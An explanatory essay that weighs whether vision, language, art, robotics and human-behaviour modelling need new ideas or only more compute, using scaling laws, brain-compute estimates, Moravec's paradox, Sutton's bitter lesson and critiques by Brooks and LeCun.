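# Are vision, language, art, robotics and the modelling of human behaviour hard problems, or only unsolved engineering?

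## What "hard" means here, and how the question arose

Vision, language, art, robotics and the modelling of human behaviour are five long-standing goals of artificial intelligence (AI). In each, researchers try to build machines that can do something most people do without special training. Machines can now do a good deal in all five, and the people who build and study them disagree about what that means. Some think these were never deep problems, and that machines can solve them given enough computing power. Others think they involve open questions that more computing power will not answer. A third group attributes the remaining difficulty to the data, the machinery, or the gap between a system that usually works and one that people can depend on.

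Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount of it comes from people using "hard" for different obstacles.

"Human level" here means what an ordinary adult can do on an ordinary day, so a machine does not have to paint like Vermeer to reach it. In vision, it includes finding the one clean mug in a full sink. In language, it includes hearing "put it back where it was" and knowing what "it" is. In art, it includes a parent making up a bedtime story good enough that the child asks for it again. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) gives an example for robotics: getting a crumpled T-shirt out of the laundry basket, working out which way round it goes, folding it, and coping when a sleeve slips. Modelling human behaviour includes correctly guessing that a colleague would turn down an invitation.

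### Five senses of "hard"

Some problems are hard because nobody has had the idea needed to solve them. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was one of these until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Before that, mathematicians had plenty of computers and a huge literature, but no argument that proved the conjecture.

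Other tasks have a known method that takes too much computing power to run. Recognising objects in photographs seems to have been like this for two decades. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) by the 1980s. Object recognition improved sharply only around 2012, after they began to run such networks on graphics chips. Large collections of labelled photographs appeared in the same years, so the chips were not the only cause.

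A problem can also be hard because nobody has the data. The programmer Steve Newman points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that language models could learn from the web and from a substantial fraction of all the books ever written. Robots have no comparable source, since hardly anyone has recorded things like the finger pressures involved in folding a shirt. But a better idea can make up for missing data. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman observed that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. The teenager has already had sixteen years of seeing and moving, but what looks like a shortage of data may still turn out to be the lack of a method that learns from less.

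Computer scientists use "hard" more strictly. They call a problem intractable when the work needed for exact answers explodes as the problem grows. Suppose a van must visit a list of addresses, and the dispatcher wants to know whether any route is shorter than a given distance. A program could try every order. With 10 addresses there are about 3.6 million orders, which a laptop can check quickly, but with 20 there are about 2.4 billion billion. Cleverer methods help a great deal, but Narayanan says there are strong mathematical reasons to think that this problem and thousands like it, known as "NP-complete", will stay hard for AI. Researchers and dispatchers settle for approximate answers. People see and talk in fractions of a second, so seeing and talking cannot require exact solutions to large problems of this kind.

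Finally, some outcomes are partly unpredictable for anyone, because they depend on chance or on details nobody recorded. Hit songs and stock prices are the usual examples, and Narayanan lists both among the tasks on which there has been essentially no progress. Of the five abilities, this matters most for modelling human behaviour, where the noise ceiling (the best score any predictor could reach) may be well below a perfect score.

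A task can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard because the necessary idea was missing, but a computer could check the proof in about a day once it was in machine-readable form. Finding the van's route is intractable in general but trivial for ten addresses. Folding a shirt involves no deep unpredictability, and it isn't intractable, since a ten-year-old can do it. It may still be hard for lack of data, an idea or a good enough robot hand.

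Most of the dispute depends on the distinction between research problems and engineering problems. A research problem needs an idea that nobody yet has, so nobody can estimate what it will cost to solve or when it will be solved. An engineering problem has a known method that improves predictably as people add money, data, compute and work. Mathematics gave an example in 2026 of how hard it is to predict when a research problem will be solved. In August, after Claude had made progress on a related question about primes, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. TechSpot quoted the number theorist James Maynard as seeing "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis. He may well have been right about those approaches, but the hypothesis was proved about three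 months later.

That episode also complicates the distinction. If an AI system can help find the missing idea, more compute may help solve a research problem, though nobody can say beforehand how much it will take. The people doing the work also cannot always tell which sort of problem they have. Newman describes large software projects in which a clever reframing suddenly makes everything simple, and others in which he works steadily until nothing is left to do. With the second kind, he wonders whether he has overcome the difficulty or missed something. He asks whether work on human-level AI might end the same way, with no key insight that anyone can point to.

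### From the 1966 summer project to Moravec's paradox

Researchers have misjudged these abilities in both directions. The best-known story comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Seymour Papert's *The Summer Vision Project* (1966) proposed in July that the summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". The target for July was modest, covering only non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces against a plain background. In August the group would move on to cigarette packets with writing on them, then to tools and cups. The program would first divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

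People often retell this as the summer in which MIT expected students to solve vision. In *50 years of computer vision*, Turk (2016) reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, told him the group was not so naive and the memo described one specific early system. The text of the memo supports his account, since it promises only part of a system and a fixed vocabulary of objects. But Papert chose the task partly because individuals could work on separate pieces of it, which is how one plans an engineering problem. Computers could not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until more than four decades later.

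By the late 1980s opinion had swung the other way. Researchers had begun to call vision and language understanding "AI-complete", a term that Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with "NP-complete". It meant that a machine could do the task fully only if it had general, human-like intelligence. It followed, as Erik Mueller wrote in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, that whoever solved one such problem could solve all the others. The label grew out of experience with expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules, which did well on restricted versions of a task but failed when anything unexpected happened. Despite its name, the label never had a formal theory behind it, because complexity theory applies to problems with a formal statement, and nobody had one for "understand this sentence". It has also held up poorly as a forecast. Machine translation was once considered AI-complete, and language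 models now translate well, but this has not given robots the ability to do the washing.

Around the same time, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a different account of the difficulty. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, and the resulting machinery runs below awareness, so using it feels effortless. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. The effort a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how much machinery it needs, and engineers should expect trouble with the skills people find effortless.

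Events in late 2026 seem at first to confirm this. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. A day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), based on results from several independent checking programs. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That autumn, according to The Conversation, no robot could reliably sort, wash, dry, fold and iron a basket of laundry, even though one had just run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. In February, Rivière and Denain had reviewed household chores one by one in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) and found that most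 had not reached commercial use, mainly because robots had difficulty coping with unfamiliar homes and objects. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described a San Francisco pilot, open to 1,000 households, that hires out a cleaning robot for $30 an hour. Experts told the broadcaster that wider adoption would take years.

Narayanan doubts that we can learn much about machines from the paradox. He argues that nobody has tested it, and that a proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate each for people and for AI, and plot the results. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither group interesting, and once they leave both out, the remaining tasks are bound to show the pattern Moravec described. This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It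 is a weaker objection to Moravec's original sentence, which correctly compared particular skills at a particular time.

The evolutionary explanation holds up less well. Machines learned to name the objects in photographs about ten years before they could hold a fluent conversation, yet sight is far older than speech and should have taken longer if age were what mattered. Narayanan suggests a rival explanation of the 2026 contrast that doesn't involve evolution, which is that AI gets good where it can make millions of attempts and receive fast, accurate feedback on each. A proof checker provides that feedback for mathematics. A robot in somebody's kitchen gets slow feedback and may break a plate each time it fails.

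### What "enough compute" can mean

Whether more computing power would close the gap depends on how fast performance improves with it, which researchers can measure. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers show it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts the totals for three OpenAI language models at about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or roughly 70 times as many at each step.

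When researchers train a series of ever larger models and plot error against compute, the points often lie close to a smooth curve. A scaling law is the formula they fit to it. In its simplest form,

error = k × C^(−b)

where C is the compute, k is a constant and b says how steeply the error falls. Suppose a developer wants to halve the error. The constant cancels out, and compute has to grow by a factor F for which F^(−b) = 1/2. So F = 2^(1/b), and everything hangs on b.

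| b | Compute needed to halve the error | Compute needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

The bottom row is realistic for language. Forethought reports that OpenAI's researchers measured an exponent of 0.050 in 2020. It also cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold each year while better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of about three, for a combined gain of twelvefold each year. At that pace, the error would halve in about seven months if b were 0.5, but would take five and a half years if b were 0.05. The last training run in those five and a half years would use more than 2,000 times the physical compute of the first.

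A problem can be tractable in theory and still require an impractical amount of compute. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows as a power of the goal, and intractable if it grows exponentially. An exponent of 0.05 means that compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy (taking accuracy as one divided by the error). Such a problem is tractable by this definition, but Forethought remarks that hardly anyone would call it tractable in practice.

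Gains in use can be noticeable even when the exponent is small. By the formula, 70 times the compute reduces the error by only about a fifth, yet Forethought calls the leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 very perceptible. The curve describes average error at predicting text, but not which abilities will come with the next reduction of a fifth or how valuable they will be.

It also assumes that the data grows along with the compute. Where data is the limit, the 2020 measurements imply that each halving of the error takes roughly 2,000 times as much data, which would be hard to get for text and harder for shirt-folding. Real curves also tend to flatten out above zero error, because some of the error comes from randomness in the data itself. So when somebody says that an ability only needs enough compute, a view with roots in what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", "enough"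 might mean what next year's budget can buy or what the whole industry would need a decade of growth to reach. If the curve levels off above the maximum error acceptable for the task, more compute won't be enough.

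## The view that enough compute dissolves these problems

Computer scientist Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The methods he meant are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, both of which improve with more computing power. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so a team gets ahead by building its own knowledge of chess or speech into the program. Over a slightly longer period, so much more computing power becomes available that a simpler program overtakes the one built on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Sutton recalls that this dismayed most of the researchers who had tried to give their programs a human understanding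 of the game. He describes much the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Together with a fact about the brain, this history yields an argument that covers all five abilities:

1. A human brain sees, talks, makes art, guides a pair of hands and predicts other people, and it does all this with a finite amount of calculation.
2. General learning methods overtake hand-built ones whenever computing power grows enough.
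3. One family of methods, large neural networks trained on large collections of data, has already taken over speech recognition, vision, text and image-making in turn.
4. Computing power will go on getting cheaper.
5. So the same methods will manage what is left, including housework and predicting what people do.

On this view, the five abilities were hard only because they needed too much computation. In 2022, an independent writer known as Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that generating video was "not that intrinsically hard, it's just computationally expensive".

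### Why predicting text might teach everything else

Gwern set out a fuller theory in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He distinguished a strong version from a weak one. The strong version holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, such as the transformer behind today's language models, they can keep enlarging it and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". The weak version, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, holds that people must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, using computing power to help them search. Only the strong version would make the remaining abilities engineering problems, because the weak version still requires research to find the algorithms.

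The strong version needs some reason to think that a network trained to predict the next character would learn to reason. Gwern offers one by describing what a model learns as its error falls during training. He measures the error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it would still take to identify the next character. A program guessing blindly among 256 symbols has an error of 8 bits. The error falls to about 5 bits once the model has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space turns up every five characters or so. Learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4 bits, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a few of them in a row can pass for human writing. People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits.

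The remaining gap consists of everything the model hasn't learned. It may predict that ice cream will melt in the freezer, or mix up which of a dozen dinner guests is scheming against whom. A model would have to learn something about how people behave to predict the guests' next lines well. Mistakes like these are rare, so correcting them barely lowers the average error. Gwern estimates that always choosing the right pronoun for somebody called Janelle would lower a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with guessing between "he" and "she". He therefore expects the last small reductions in error to require the most intelligence. This would help explain why 70 times the compute can make such a noticeable difference while cutting the average error by only about a fifth.

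Gwern also answers the objection that a network would just memorise its training data. Small networks trained on few examples often do. But the web contains too many sums to memorise, and after enough of them the simplest way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic. He cites a similar effect in the video game CoinRun. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to handle new ones.

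All this supports the claim that a model with a low enough error would have to understand a great deal, but training might not get the error that low. Gwern listed the ways it might fail. There might not be enough text in existence, the networks might have to be impossibly large, or they might keep absorbing trivial facts without ever learning to reason. He had long felt the argument was too much like a magic trick. GPT-3 persuaded him because its error fell about as far as expected from the scaling laws, at an estimated cost of only about $5 million. Even then, he knew of nobody who could say which abilities the next reduction in error would bring.

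Learning from text solves only part of the robotics problem. Gwern points to SayCan, a Google system in which a language model plans the steps when somebody asks a robot to fetch a can of Coke. But engineers had trained the robot's movements separately.

### The argument from problems that turned out to be easier

Supporters on AI forums in 2022 argued instead that people are bad at judging which problems are hard. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so it cannot multiply arbitrarily long numbers in a single step. The models of the time still made mistakes in simple addition, yet they had begun to solve problems from high school mathematics competitions. Supporters said that if a program with such an obvious limitation could solve these problems, they must require less intelligence than people had assumed. They thought people should stop presuming that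 any problem machines cannot yet solve is a deep one.

Competition mathematics is a useful case because researchers forecast how large a model it would require. In 2021 they released MATH, a collection of competition problems on which a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%. Extending the trend at the time, they calculated that a language model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to do as well. In 2022 Google's Minerva got about half the problems right with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. It beat the forecast through changes in method as well as compute. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, let it write out its working, and took the most common of many answers. These were fairly simple changes to a known method, which is encouraging for anyone who expects the remaining obstacles to be shallow.

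Sceptics replied that even a bad chess program beats most people, since most people have never studied chess, and that competition problems likewise reward a small stock of recipes. Supporters answered that nobody has shown human intelligence to be more than a large stock of recipes. They may be right, but machines' past successes are a biased sample, because they come from the tasks that existing methods could handle and leave out those that have so far resisted them. Folding laundry may also turn out to be easy, but success in competition mathematics is only weak evidence that it will.

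### Counting the brain's arithmetic

If a brain gets by on a finite amount of calculation, that amount can be estimated. In *Power and Presence*, Hans Moravec (1998), after whom the paradox is named, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He wrote that about a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in its own patch of the picture, and that the retina handles about ten pictures a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so ten million detections a second would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its equivalent at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

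He used the estimate to explain decades of disappointment. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that the computers available to robotics researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990, although they became much cheaper. That is a thousandth of the computing power he thought was needed to match one retina. If he was right, Papert's summer workers could not have built anything like human sight in 1966, however good their ideas. By the mid-1990s researchers had 100-MIPS workstations, and robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances fast. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. By his own figure he was about right, since a top gaming graphics card now does close to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

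Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the machine that played Kasparov, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

The retina is a less reliable basis for these estimates than it looks. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). In a summary of that work, he notes that the retina also anticipates movement, signals when something expected is missing, and adapts to the light. Neural networks that imitate its output more closely use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, whereas Moravec had allowed 10⁹. Scaling those figures up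 to the whole brain gives anything from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a count of the signals between nerve cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. He thinks a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. A simple model uses about one arithmetic operation per signal, and he allows up to 100 in case the signals' effects are complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Working out whether each neuron fires takes about as many again, at 100 to a million operations a second per neuron. He expects learning to fit into the same range. The brain's other forms of signalling should add little, because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

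He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. Both figures assume that somebody has the right software, "which may be very hard to create". In 2020, a $10,000 chip did 10¹⁴ operations a second and a billion-dollar supercomputer did 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵, and companies now run clusters of more than 100,000 of them.

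Training compute has to be estimated separately, because a network must run a vast number of times to learn. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. A rough human counterpart to training is the computation a person's brain does while they grow up. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which spread over eighteen years (about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds) is about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

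| Assumed operations per second in the brain | Operations in 18 years | GPT-4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10²¹ | about 3,500 times as many |
| 10¹⁵ (his best guess) | 6 × 10²³ | about 35 times as many |
| 10¹⁷ (high end) | 6 × 10²⁵ | about a third as many |

If training compute has kept growing fourfold a year since GPT-4, the largest runs of late 2026 take a few times 10²⁷ operations, well above every row of the table. This makes it hard to argue that brains do too much calculation for computers to match, though the uncertainty is large enough that it could still be true.

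The same numbers count against the simplest form of the view, which is that only compute is missing. If that were true, the largest training runs should already have produced a machine that can do the laundry. Supporters can reply that developers used nearly all of that compute on text, images and computer code, and that a robot has to react in a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the model it can use. Gwern doubted in 2022 that a robot could run a model with 100 billion parameters fast enough, unless only part of the model ran at a time. Both replies are reasonable, but the first implies that suitable data is the bottleneck.

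The estimates also don't give the minimum amount of compute needed. Carlsmith compares himself to somebody who wants to build a brick bridge and counts the bricks in the only existing one. That many bricks is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. By the same reasoning, a worse design might use just as many and fail to cross the river.

### Evolution's share of the work

A working brain proves that a physical object can do all five things, but not that a transformer can, or that any method now in use would find the right parameters for one. The brain also has hands and skin to work with, which matter for physical tasks such as doing laundry.

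The eighteen-year estimate also leaves out the brain's evolution. Natural selection shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, so a baby's brain doesn't start as a random network. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used his figures to forecast AI, estimated that all those nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations. That is more than ten trillion times a training run of a few times 10²⁷. If developers had to repeat this evolutionary search with that much computation, training runs would have to keep growing fourfold every year for more than two decades.

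Supporters do not think they have to repeat evolution. It worked blindly and got very little information from each life, whereas training adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. Networks also learn from the products of brains that have already evolved. Gwern observes that people constantly produce writing and video that implicitly depend on logic, on cause and effect, and on the fact that objects persist when nobody is looking. A network that learns to predict this material can pick up some of what evolution and culture took so long to develop. This reply is strong for language and pictures but weaker for handling objects, because people rarely record how hard they grip things.

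Gwern also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. Wiener was thinking of the atomic bomb, because every government learned from its use that such a weapon was possible. But AI researchers have known since the field began that brains produce intelligence, and that didn't get them halfway. Gwern blames the hardware. He recalls older papers that proposed the right idea, such as training a single model on several kinds of data, when there wasn't enough data or compute to make it work, so minor improvements to conventional networks beat them. He writes that the algorithms did come once the compute was built.

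That sentence partly supports the weak version, since people still had to devise the algorithms. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected to Sutton's essay on similar grounds, saying that its successes still depended on human ingenuity. Supporters of the strong version would like network design to matter little once the network is large enough, and in 2022 Gwern thought the evidence pointed that way. In a note added in 2025, he called the idea still plausible but reported that the simplest networks have "remained distinctly inferior" and that nobody uses them in practice. So at least one idea, the transformer's method of relating each word to the others, is still needed.

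### The case in 2025 and 2026

Some supporters now make a narrower claim. In 2025 two Anthropic researchers told Dwarkesh Patel that even if algorithms stopped improving, existing ones could automate most white-collar work within two to five years, given enough of the right data. They expected robotics to lag behind, and joked that one bad outcome would be a decade or so in which people were most useful as the machines' hands. On this view, automating desk work is an engineering problem, but one limited by data rather than compute.

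Gwern's notes from 2025 record mixed results for the broader theory. In 2020 he had wondered whether GPT-3 would lead to far larger models that learned from text, video and robot data and were then trained on thousands of tasks. His 2025 answer is "Roughly, yes". He had also expected that images doctored to cause errors would stop working on the largest vision models, which he now calls unproven, partly because researchers turned to smaller models. He had expected models to keep learning throughout their lives if developers simply kept training them. He still thinks research strongly supports this, but adds that nobody yet does it in practice.

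Supporters can now answer the objection that ideas still have to come from somewhere by citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. The proof supports the weak version of the view more directly than the strong one, since compute served as a tool in the search for an idea. Robotics may gain less from such help because its feedback is slower.

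Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that today's language models rely heavily on human knowledge, in the form of everything people have written, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He would regard that as another instance of the bitter lesson. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprinted Sutton's 2019 essay that same month and asked how far its lesson extends. Its successes so far have been in games with exact rules and in tasks for which people had already recorded millions of examples, and handling a basket of laundry is neither kind of task.

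## The view that these remain open research problems

Most people who disagree with Sutton accept that compute has mattered a great deal. They argue that each success also needed an idea, and that nobody has yet found the right one for some of the five abilities. Those abilities would then be hard in the sense that used to apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes a May 2025 New York Times article that attributed this view to many scientists. The article was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the whole range of human abilities. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, said that "the technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there". According to the article, the idea AGI still needs might turn up tomorrow, but the industry would then need years to develop it.

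### The parts that people designed

Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in a 2019 post called *A Better Lesson*. He chose the example of image labelling, a task in computer vision, which was one of Sutton's own examples. The networks behind the 2012 breakthrough were convolutional networks, which slide the same small pattern detectors over every part of a picture. A detector that has learned to recognise a cat's ear in one corner will therefore recognise it anywhere else. Engineers built this property into the networks. Brooks thought it would be pedantic to make a network learn that objects can appear anywhere, and that doing so would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude". He also thought the networks suffered because engineers had not built in other abilities, such as colour constancy, which lets people see a white shirt as white in both sunshine and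 lamplight.

By 2025, companies building humanoid robots hoped to repeat the success of end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to turn raw input into final output with no hand-designed steps in between. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objected that people had always chosen the two "ends", the input and the output.

His clearest example is speech recognition. A computer measures the signal from a microphone perhaps 16,000 times a second. Software then boosts the high frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants, and cuts the signal into overlapping frames about 25 milliseconds long, each holding 400 measurements. A Fourier transform calculates how strong each frequency is within a frame. The software groups these frequencies into bands, usually narrower at low pitches, where human hearing is more discriminating, and takes the logarithm of each band's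 strength, because people perceive loudness roughly logarithmically. The network therefore receives a short list of band strengths for each frame instead of the raw wave. Much of this processing goes back to telephone engineers, who needed to fit more calls onto a wire and worked out which parts of a voice listeners could do without. People had already removed much of the irrelevant information before the network began to learn.

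Brooks makes a similar point about images. A camera sends out pixels one at a time, row by row, and software puts them back into a grid so that neighbouring pixels are next to each other again. The convolutional design goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima, who in the 1970s modelled it on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

Text is Brooks's weakest example. Software splits writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "ing" and "pre", drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000. It then turns each token into a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). But as Brooks explains, the software finds the tokens by counting what is common in the training text, and it learns the numbers in training too. People chose this scheme, but the software learned most of the details from data. Brooks's further point, that the transformer itself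 is a massive piece of human design, is stronger.

Researchers have tested whether networks need built-in structure by removing it. In 2020 Google's Vision Transformer dropped nearly all of the convolutional design. It cut each photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and learned how the squares related to one another. After training on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 300 million photographs, it matched or beat them. In 2021 DeepMind's Perceiver went further and took in each of a photograph's roughly 50,000 pixels separately. It labelled 78% of ImageNet test pictures correctly when the researchers supplied the position of each pixel, and about 71% when it had to learn the layout. Speech researchers have also trained networks to learn their own filters from the raw sound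 wave.

If Brooks means that people must design the input, his argument doesn't hold for raw-pixel vision, because a network can learn for itself that neighbouring pixels belong together. His claim that this takes far more resources holds up better, although the increase was nearer two orders of magnitude than many, since the Vision Transformer needed some 200 times as many photographs to catch up. Good design had reduced the need for data, so doing without it only costs money when photographs are plentiful. But design may determine whether a system works at all when data is scarce, as Brooks says it is for touch, which nobody has learned to record and replay as people do sights and sounds.

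### The ideas that may be missing

A list of missing ideas deserves some suspicion, because experts have been wrong before about what machines need. Researchers long expected that a machine would have to connect words with experience of the world before it could use them well. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that a machine ought to roam the countryside if it was to find things out for itself. Brooks admits that language models bewildered him, because they became fluent with experience only of text.

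Even so, several researchers who helped to create the current methods name much the same gaps. One is continual learning. Developers normally fix a language model's parameters after training, so it learns nothing lasting from the work it does afterwards. A new employee who hears that a colleague hates breakfast meetings will still remember it months later, and will have guessed that the colleague won't want an early train either. A model can use that fact months later only if a person or some software includes it in the model's input again.

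Sutton considers this a flaw in the design of language models. He told Patel in 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens can show whether they acted well, and he expected learning on the job to require a different kind of system. His view is awkward for the compute side because he wrote *The Bitter Lesson*.

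Supporters of scaling reply that a model can reread long notes, and that developers can retrain it as often as they can afford to. Gwern thinks further training would be enough if somebody did it. Notes work well for facts like the breakfast meetings, but poorly for skills such as folding. Retraining tends to make a network lose some of what it knew. Developers can limit this loss by mixing old examples with the new ones, which takes more compute. It therefore seems that a better idea would help continual learning a great deal, and that developers can get part of the same benefit by spending more money.

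Learning from video raises a different difficulty. A language model can give a probability to each of 50,000 possible next tokens, but nobody can list the possible next frames of a film. Even a grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ versions. This is weaker evidence of a hard problem than it seems, because there are also astronomically many possible pages of text, and models handle those by predicting one token at a time. They can treat pictures the same way, and the quality of generated video suggests that Gwern was largely right to call learning from video a matter of expense.

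Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, has a better objection, which is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant. When a car approaches a junction on a windy day, for example, nobody can predict, or needs to predict, how each leaf on the trees will move. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its computation on details like these.

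*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a different training target. One network, an encoder, summarises the visible part of a video as a list of numbers. Another encoder does the same for the hidden part, such as the next few seconds. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second summary from the first, and training reduces the error between the predicted summary and the real one. Because the model doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, the encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the car. They could also eliminate the error by giving every video the same summary, which would make the predictions useless, so the training procedure has to include something that keeps the summaries informative.

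LeCun wanted such a predictor to serve as a world model, which estimates what will follow if the machine takes a given action. To plan, the machine would use the world model to predict where various series of actions would lead, score the results against its goal, and carry out the best series. For long tasks he proposed planning at several levels. The top level might plan to get the washing done by lunchtime, a lower one to empty the washing machine, and the lowest to move a hand towards its door. Searching through muscle movements alone would be hopeless because the number of combinations multiplies at each step. LeCun regarded how to learn these levels as an open question.

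In 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested part of the proposal with a model called V-JEPA 2. Its researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model could then guide an arm in laboratories it had never seen, and in 65 to 80% of attempts it picked up an unfamiliar object and put it where the researchers wanted. This task is much simpler than doing laundry, but the model learned it from very little robot experience. LeCun, who argues that language models are not enough, left Meta at the end of the year and founded a company to build world models.

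Supporters of scaling can claim some of the credit for V-JEPA 2, a large transformer that learned from an enormous amount of data. LeCun's contribution was to change what it had to predict. Minerva's designers also changed the method, and most people would call that change engineering. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes LeCun's claim more precise. Mathematicians have shown that large enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, presumably including world models. It is still an open question whether a network can learn a world model from text alone. A supporter of scaling can accept that the answer may be no and add video to the training data.

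Models that also train on video may still not learn the effects of acting. Somebody who has only watched streets knows that open umbrellas go with rain, but opening an umbrella does not cause rain. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a theory review otherwise very favourable to large predictive models, concludes that prediction alone is insufficient for agents that act, and that they may need new methods of learning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a similar point about interventions in 2018. Models can learn some effects of actions from what people write, and developers now also train models by letting them act and rewarding success.

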